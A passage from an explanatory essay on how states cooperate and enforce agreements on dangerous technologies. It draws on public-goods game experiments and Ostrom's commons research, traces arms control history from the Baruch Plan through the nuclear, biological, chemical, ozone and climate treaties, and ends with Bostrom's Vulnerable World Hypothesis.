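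People will also choose to live under penalties. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose in each of 30 rounds between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members could not. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, more than nine in ten were in it and contributed nearly all their money to a shared fund, while contributions in the other group had fallen almost to nothing.

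In the experiment, each group had its own pot, so people who stayed outside the successful group got nothing from it. Countries outside a climate treaty or a ban on a dangerous pathogen still share the benefit, so the experiment is weaker evidence that states would eventually choose to join such an agreement if it carried penalties. It is a better guide to clubs that can keep their benefits to themselves, such as Nordhaus's club with its tariffs.

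Punishment can also fall on the wrong people. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, 2008) reports results from much the same game, played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some of this was probably revenge for earlier punishment. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 18 units out of 20 in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common in societies with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law. A treaty that leaves penalties to its members runs a similar risk, because a powerful member could penalize a rival that had kept the rules.

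A much larger experiment helps explain why punishment works in some settings and backfires in others. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online for *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* and tested 360 versions of the game, with 2 to 20 players and 1 to 30 rounds. They ran the versions in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.

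Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but it destroyed money, because both the punisher and the punished paid. Alsobay and colleagues measured the overall effect on a scale where a group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything. Punishment lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave, which tested 20 new pairs several times each, the average fell only from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the effect varied widely between settings. In one second-wave setting punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised it from 0.63 to 0.81.

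Whether players could talk to one another was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk. How much a punishment took from its target relative to what the punisher paid, which many earlier studies had focused on, hardly mattered. People also struggled to predict which settings would go well, and none of 553 forecasters, 53 of them academics, did better than a statistical model trained on the first wave.

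Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), reports that letting people communicate, even without penalties, reduces overharvesting and raises their joint earnings, although standard game theory predicts that promises nobody can enforce will have no effect. Diplomacy may therefore achieve more than the treaty models suggest, and penalties may do harm where the parties are no longer talking.

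### Sharing the cost of avoiding a disaster

In these games a free rider makes everyone slightly poorer. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) describes a game with a larger possible loss. Thirty groups of six students played it, and each student started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 per player, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, each group faced a known risk that all its members would lose their remaining money.

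| Risk of losing everything if the group falls short | Average result of giving nothing, if the group then falls short | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A player who gave a fair share to a successful group kept €20. With a 10 per cent risk, it made sense to give nothing and risk the loss. With a 90 per cent risk, success was worth five times as much to each player as giving nothing and failing, yet half of the groups still failed. Many groups failed narrowly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* calls a near miss the worst possible outcome, because the players have already given up much of their money and may then lose the rest.

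In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether cooperation depends on people knowing how much they must contribute to avoid a loss. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each player had 20 chips to contribute or keep, some worth much more than others, and could make a pledge before deciding. In some groups, the players knew that they would each lose €15 unless the group contributed 150 chips, and most of these groups contributed enough. Cooperation changed little when the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, but it collapsed when the required contribution could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

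In that range, each extra chip cut the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the player who gave it and €1.50 to the group. The more valuable chips cost €1 each, so players lost money by giving them even though the group gained. In a follow-up experiment in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range, and groups often avoided the disaster once the uncertainty was small enough. Research that locates a danger more precisely can therefore help people cooperate, even if it doesn't reduce the danger.

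Players in both experiments started with equal amounts. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated Milinski's high-risk game but gave players in some groups different starting amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer players contributed more than the richer ones, sometimes twice as much. Communication also helps when risks are shared, though not everyone seems to respond to it. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about players' feelings and expectations encouraged cooperative people to persist when their group was behind, but committed free riders ignored them.

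### From villages to states

States find cooperation harder than the communities Ostrom studied did, even though the world has only about 200 governments and fifteenth-century Castellón had about a thousand irrigators. Those irrigators and their families expected to farm the same land for generations, and none of Ostrom's communities had members who differed greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity. States differ enormously in wealth and military power. They also cannot banish another state from the planet the way a village can banish a thief.

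Governments also find it harder to see what others are doing. Villagers in Törbel could watch each other's cows walk up the mountain, and a Valencian farmer could see the water in his neighbour's ditch. A government cannot normally see into a rival's laboratory, so monitoring has to be deliberate and is expensive. The students in the experiments had even better information than the farmers, because a screen showed them exactly what the others had contributed. They also risked only a few euros, and no player was strong enough to be safe from punishment.

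Ostrom thought that some of her findings applied to global problems. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), a World Bank paper, she argued against waiting for a global treaty. She recommended *polycentric governance*, in which many overlapping authorities make rules and none is supreme. Cutting emissions often brings local benefits as well as global ones. A family that insulates its house saves on heating, and a city with fewer cars has cleaner air. Households, cities, regions and countries can therefore start now, learn from one another's mistakes and build the trust that a larger agreement would need. She acknowledged that some would still free ride and that factories might move to places with weaker rules.

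This argument is strong in the case of climate change, where contributions add up. A polycentric system also avoids the single point of failure that worries critics of world government. But the argument is much weaker for a weakest-link danger such as an engineered pathogen, because good biosecurity in a hundred countries does not make up for its absence in one.

Polycentric governance can still reduce such a danger, because overlapping authorities can catch one another's mistakes. If a funder, a national regulator and a foreign inspector each had an independent 90 per cent chance of noticing a forbidden experiment, only one in a thousand would escape all three. But this works only for laboratories that all three can examine. If a government funds the work itself and bars foreign inspectors, the only check left is its own regulator.

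The irrigation districts could also survive a good deal of cheating. Castellón recorded about 200 thefts of water a year, and its system remained stable. Ostrom calls the rate of obedience remarkable, but it would have been far too low if each theft could have destroyed the whole district. Even at a one-in-a-thousand chance per theft, the chance of destruction would have been about 18 per cent a year.

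Ostrom recognised that a single breach can sometimes do so much harm that a community cannot tolerate even one. Her example is the Japanese village of Shiwa during a severe drought, when a farmer could take water illegally by breaking the dikes. The temptation was so strong that the villagers could not trust even the guards. All the adult men therefore patrolled the dikes every night, watching one another, until the emergency ended. They did this without a ruler, but nobody could opt out of being watched. States that wanted similar protection against an engineered pathogen would have to keep watching one another's laboratories for as long as anyone knew how to make it.

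## What have treaties on dangerous technologies achieved, and with how much enforcement?

Early in 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run much of its wartime research, had warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. That January, a State Department committee asked five consultants how an international body might control atomic energy. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. The consultants began by trying to design a system of inspection, but within two months they had unanimously decided that inspection alone would fail.

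### Owning the mines instead of inspecting them

Most of the steps towards building an atomic power station also help a country build a bomb. If countries could mine uranium and run reactors after promising not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, thought this would take an enormous staff, including about 300 inspectors for a single plant of one type that separated uranium for bombs. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students. They would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they wouldn't know what to look for if a factory worked on a principle they had never heard of.

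The consultants doubted that capable people would want to be inspectors. They expected the work to attract the kind of men who had enforced Prohibition. Foreign officials prying into mines and factories would cause resentment everywhere, including in America, and every inspection would imply doubt about the host country's good faith. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

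*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the dangerous plants, and do its own research so that no country could get ahead of it. Countries and companies could keep the safe work, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine. Inspectors would then not have to guess at anyone's purpose, because it would be a violation for anyone other than the Authority to open a uranium mine.

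The plan relied on a *chokepoint*, a scarce input or facility that a dangerous activity requires. The chokepoint was uranium, the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were few. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly harder if someone learned to get atomic energy from clay or iron. Their Authority belongs at level 5 of the enforcement scale, though it would have run an industry in addition to carrying out inspections.

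### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet objections

Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 and added a demand that violators be punished. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, even one against itself. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the rules on atomic weapons. He argued that a country might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, leaving too little time for a long debate. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system was working. Punishing a great power could have meant war, and the Authority would have had no army to fight one, so even Baruch's version did not reach level 6.

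Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every state would renounce atomic weapons, destroy any it had within three months of ratification, and punish violations under its own laws, with no international inspectors. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal thoroughly disingenuous and said inspection was the basic issue (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). According to *Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time in Papers Past, Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the Security Council could still impose sanctions and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

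Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up its protection first. Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation, explains why in *A forerunner of the NPT?*. The United States was shrinking its army and relied on its bombs to balance the Soviet divisions in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret to protect itself from those bombs. The Authority's first task, a worldwide survey of uranium, would have sent foreigners into the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up its last bomb.

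Soviet leaders also had reason to fear the Authority itself. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). Baruch was asking a government that could count on only two votes out of twelve to give up the veto, its main protection against the majority. Gromyko later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

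In June 1947 he went some way towards accepting inspection. He proposed an international commission whose own inspectors would visit mines and plants periodically and investigate suspicious cases. The commission could only recommend punishment to the Security Council, where the veto would remain. Goldschmidt thinks this plan closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1948 the United States had only about two dozen bombs, too few to hide a significant number, and Goldschmidt believes a universal treaty like this could probably have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it.

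That seems too hopeful. The first Soviet reactor started up just before the December vote, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, watched the Soviet position at the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable, according to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. American policy was hardly more open, since Congress had passed a law in July 1946 that ended nuclear collaboration even with Britain. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), conclude that radical plans for control can win broad support when the danger is existential, but that this support "can be tenuous and cynical".

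### What later agreements settled for

The main agreements since then have all left the dangerous activity under national control. The levels in this table are partly a matter of judgement, because several agreements are weaker in practice than as written.

| Agreement | What it restricts | Who checks | What a violator faces | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons, except in five states | International inspectors | Sanctions if the Security Council agrees, and sometimes attack by other states | 4 |
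| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | Nobody | A complaint to the Security Council | 2 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Members report their own figures | Loss of trade and funding | 2 for checking, 4 for penalties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | International inspectors | Loss of voting rights, and referral to the UN | 4 |
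| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Rich countries' greenhouse gases | Experts who review national reports | Deeper cuts in the next period | 4 on paper |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Greenhouse gases, by targets each state sets | Experts who review national reports | Criticism | 2 |

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) surveyed the rules on dangers that could kill a tenth of humanity or more. It found that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, but that the institutions often lack clear means of enforcement and have largely failed to solve the underlying collective action problem.

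### Nine nuclear-armed states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, has unequal terms. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear bombs because they had tested them before 1967, but they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, members would share peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

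In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Kennedy was warning of what might happen if governments did nothing, and they took other measures besides the treaty. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for their own bombs. It also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to abandon secret weapons work. South Africa built six bombs, then chose to dismantle them before joining the treaty in 1991.

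The treaty is also the nearest thing to a test of what Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants predicted about inspection. Inspectors mainly check the nuclear material that a government declares, using accounts, cameras and seals. Iraq was a member but ran a secret bomb programme alongside its declared sites, and outsiders understood its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then drew up an agreement giving inspectors wider access, but it applies only in countries that accept it. Inspection has worked better at declared sites, where no country is known to have made a bomb from material while inspectors were monitoring it. North Korea expelled its inspectors before doing so.

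If the International Atomic Energy Agency finds a violation, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The five states with vetoes on the Council are the same five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, so each can block any penalty for its own failure to disarm. The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

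Powerful states have sometimes used force without the Council's permission. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which belongs to the treaty, although Israel does not. The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched most of the way to weapons grade.

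The treaty has other problems as of 2026. Its review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed document. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, which weakens the five nuclear states' claim to be meeting their commitment to pursue disarmament. Even so, North Korea remains the only member to have announced its withdrawal.

### Secrets that inspectors might learn

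Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse arms control because inspectors who can see whether a state is arming may also see where it is weak. They point out that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could let others look wherever they liked, and then any cheating would be obvious. A workable agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain by attacking or by building up its own forces.

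Those two requirements can conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if caught. It will keep the agreement only if the chance of detection is at least 75 per cent. Satellites and spies already give its rival a 35 per cent chance of detecting cheating. Inspectors can raise that, but every extra 10 percentage points also reveals secrets that would be worth 5 to the rival in a war. If the rival gains 15 from the agreement, it will prefer to exploit the secrets once they are worth more than 15, so the state can safely allow inspections only up to a 65 per cent chance of detection. That is below the 75 per cent needed to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

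Better satellites could make an agreement possible by reaching the required 75 per cent without any inspectors. A new method of inspection that reveals half as much could also work, because it would raise the safe limit to 95 per cent and allow any level between 75 and 95. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection gave away no useful secrets, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the state could open up until any cheating was sure to be caught. Both sides would then save the cost of the arms race.

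Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is their example of failure. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal safety. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. Captured recordings show him and his officials discussing whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

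Coe and Vaynman think that thorough inspections could have satisfied Washington, and that without this trade-off there would have been no war. They cite the team that searched Iraq after the invasion as evidence that such inspections were practical. But that team had access because the invasion had removed the government that refused to grant it. Proof of disarmament also might not have been enough to prevent war, since the same article describes a long American campaign to overthrow Saddam.

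The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is better evidence that inspection can work. The missiles it banned travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape satellites. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. In the second round, American negotiators suggested placing inspectors at a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspections might embarrass their generals but would hardly affect the balance of power.

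The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under this treaty, a level 3 agreement between equals. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

Some dispute that inspection was what mattered. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its adversaries want to overturn the existing order. Coe and Vaynman argue, in effect, that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. The 1987 treaty doesn't settle the dispute, because Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader between the two rounds of talks, so Soviet aims may have changed along with the inspection method. Nor do the two powers' earlier talks on long-range missiles, which failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972. By then satellites had made monitoring easier, but relations had also improved.

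### Biological weapons without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when a weapon is small, quick to make and hard to tell from something civilian. Biological weapons have all three traits. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a pathogen, and an inspector looking for pathogens may learn a drug company's secrets.

The United States gave up its biological weapons before a treaty required it to. President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, partly because he thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The Biological Weapons Convention followed, and almost every country has joined, though Israel has not. The convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

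The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, was part of a secret effort that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no outside body had the right to check. The world learned the scale of the programme mainly from scientists who defected, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

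Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating an inspection system. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats but would expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets. If it was right on both counts, the proposed inspections met neither of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

A working group set up in 2022 took up verification again and hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but it works by consensus, so any member can block it. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using artificial intelligence for verification. At the start of 2026 the convention still had no inspectors. It has helped establish a norm, since no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. But the Soviet case shows how little such a norm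 may restrain a government that can work in secret.

### The chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most intrusive inspection rules of any agreement in the table. Inspectors from the treaty's organisation in The Hague visit declared sites and watch the destruction of weapons. Any member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected government can cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to the accusation, which eases the trade-off much as the missile sensor did.

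In almost thirty years, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has demanded a challenge inspection. A government that demanded one and found nothing would look foolish and might face a demand in return. When enforcement is left to members, these risks can deter them from using their right to demand inspections, which makes that right much less useful.

The convention has still achieved a great deal. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which completed the destruction of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. Most of these weapons belonged to the United States and Russia, which both had reasons to get rid of them because they were old, dangerous to store, and of little military use to countries with nuclear weapons. Egypt and North Korea have not joined the convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

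Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only under threat of attack. In August 2013 its forces killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in a suburb of Damascus, and the United States prepared to strike. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes, and foreign ships had carried the last of it away by June 2014. But President Assad had kept some back. International investigators found that his air force used sarin again in 2017, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate later that year. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

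A threat of force removed most, but not all, of a weak state's arsenal in less than a year, after years of persuasion had failed to do so. Once a great power was protecting Assad, the treaty's members could impose almost no penalty that mattered to him.

### Why ozone was easier than climate

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country now belongs to it. Members have ended about 99 per cent of their production and use of the main controlled chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

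Members could not trade in the restricted chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. China and India joined only after the other members agreed in 1990 to create a fund, paid for by rich members, to cover poorer countries' extra costs. The fund has since spent several billion dollars. When Russia missed a deadline in the 1990s, the other members limited its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close the factories that made them.

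These measures probably worked so well because the problem was easy. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they developed substitutes at a tolerable cost. The American government estimated that even if the United States acted alone, the benefits of fewer skin cancers would far outweigh its costs, so in Barrett's terms it had no reason to free ride.

The protocol also worked despite some cheating. Around 2012, emissions of a banned CFC began to rise, and scientists measuring the air traced much of the increase to factories in eastern China. The Chinese government closed the illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. The illegal emissions had lasted for years but did too little damage to stop the ozone layer from recovering.

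The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions, but only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. It could avoid this penalty by refusing a target for that period or by leaving the treaty. Japan refused a target regardless of the penalty. Canada, which was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, withdrew before the penalty could apply.

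The Paris climate agreement dropped penalties, and nearly every country joined. Each government sets its own target and reports on its progress, and a committee can offer help but cannot punish. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Many countries have expanded clean energy since 2015, partly because solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper, but global carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising. Governments could replace CFCs without most citizens noticing, but fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. A penalty large enough to force a country off them would also hurt the countries imposing it.

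### Few cases and a good deal of luck

The agreements with stronger enforcement seem to have done better. The ozone and chemical agreements, which have penalties or inspectors, eliminated most of what they targeted, while the biological convention had neither and failed to stop an enormous secret programme. But six agreements are a very small sample, and states accept inspectors and penalties most readily when they have little to lose by complying. CFCs had substitutes and old nerve gas had little use, so both agreements might have succeeded with weaker rules.

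Harsh enforcement can look less effective than it is, because states tend to use sanctions and force against the governments least willing to comply, such as North Korea's. A list of treaties also leaves out the ones that governments never managed to sign, which can make arms control look easier than it was. Coe and Vaynman describe how, between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit aircraft and armies.

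The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that the world can do without stronger enforcement, though some people infer this from it. If the risk of such a war had been 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 80 years from 1946 to 2026 would have been about 92 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would still have been about 45 per cent. Survival is therefore compatible with a risk that nobody should accept, and only survivors can look back at the record. In September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, safety depended partly on the judgment of the officer on duty rather than on any treaty. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

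Much of the success was voluntary. Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return, South Africa dismantled its own nuclear bombs, and most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never tried to build any. The 1987 missile treaty was a bargain that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted. Countries joined the Montreal Protocol out of a mix of self-interest, payments and the threat of lost trade. Iraq's disarmament in the 1990s and Syria's in 2013 were plainly coerced, and American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear weapons programs came close to coercion.

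None of these successes needed a world authority, because powerful states supplied whatever coercion there was. They could coerce only governments that were much weaker or depended on their protection. No state could coerce the Soviet Union, whose scientists went on developing anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons for more than fifteen years after the ban took effect.

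## Could some technologies be survivable only under mass surveillance and global enforcement?

The Soviet effort to turn diseases into weapons employed tens of thousands of people, and building a nuclear bomb still takes an industrial-scale effort. Treaties can focus on governments because hardly anyone else could make such weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers what would happen if an invention put that much destructive power within reach of ordinary people, or gave governments a much stronger reason to use the power they have.

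Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. Balls can't be put back, because people can't un-invent a technology.

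### A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb using one turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only two sheets of glass, a metal object and an electric current.

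Szilard would first have tried to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish related work, he would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the secret. If he had told 100 of them and each had a 5 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that all 100 kept quiet would have been about 0.6 per cent.

The American government could have closed university physics departments without saying why. The students it expelled would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some of them would have worked it out. Physicists abroad would have made the same discovery anyway.

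After a few cities had been destroyed, governments would have tried to confiscate the materials. They needed metal too much to ban it, and although they could have banned glass and seized batteries, pieces of glass would have lain around for decades and some people would have hidden batteries. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, people abandon others, and the survivors live without electricity. The police raid homes, pay informers and summarily execute anyone who has forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb, but the knowledge survives, so whoever rebuilds faces the same danger.

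Nuclear weapons are hard to make because of physical facts that nobody knew when Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. The next discovery of that kind could lead to a weapon that is easy to make.

### What the hypothesis is

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines both quoted phrases precisely.

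Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and is more than twice the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent at most and largely recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to identify disasters bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of a whole region.

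The *semi-anarchic default condition* is the present state of the world, and it has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, states cannot reliably solve coordination problems with each other, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, called the *apocalyptic residual*, want to cause destruction and are not deterred by penalties.

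As with nuclear war, survival so far is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that people have made 500 million inventions and that each had a one in 720 million chance of being a black ball. They would have had about a 50 per cent chance of surviving this long, and would have the same chance of surviving the next 500 million inventions. A safe record rules out a high risk per invention, but people now invent so much that a tiny risk per invention could still add up.

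### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by who does the damage and why.

| Type | His example | Who does the damage | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | A few people who want destruction | Policing of individuals, plus global governance if any state refuses to police |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful states with a strong incentive | Global governance |
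| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | Responsible people who misjudge a risk | Mainly better risk assessment |

Whether a weapon creates a type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to make and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if the same five people could make a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He points out that both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

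The "safe first strike" scenario is a variation on the Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because its enemy could not find all its submarines, so neither had much to gain from striking first. If submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would survive more or less intact and the other would not. Each would then have reason to strike out of fear that the other was about to. Better policing at home would not help, because the governments themselves are the danger. It might even make things worse, since states with firm control over their people have been able to tax and conscript them for bloodier wars.

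In the "worse global warming" scenario, the planet heats by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3, but no single driver or factory matters much. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, so governments could fine polluters afterwards instead of stopping each one in advance, and they could tolerate a few escaping the fines. The hard part would be getting enough governments to adopt the rules. A Type 2b vulnerability like this one might require closer surveillance only if the harmful activity were hard to see.

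A type 0 disaster happens by mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. The yield was 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they made no comparable mistake. Bostrom imagines a purer example of a type 0 disaster, in which a physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter called "strange matter", even though every calculation had put the chance of that at almost zero.

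Bostrom's remedies are poorly suited to this last type, type 0. By his definition, the people responsible for such a disaster would have gone ahead even if perfectly coordinated, because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. A world authority could make the same mistake, though it could at least stop a less careful laboratory from continuing after another had found a problem. And Bostrom claims only that policing and global governance together would deal with most vulnerabilities.

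Some dangers would require both mass surveillance and global enforcement. If individuals could cause a global catastrophe, states would have to police their people with almost perfect reliability, and global governance would have to compel any state that refused, even if it refused only to protect its citizens' privacy.

### Why weaker measures might not be enough

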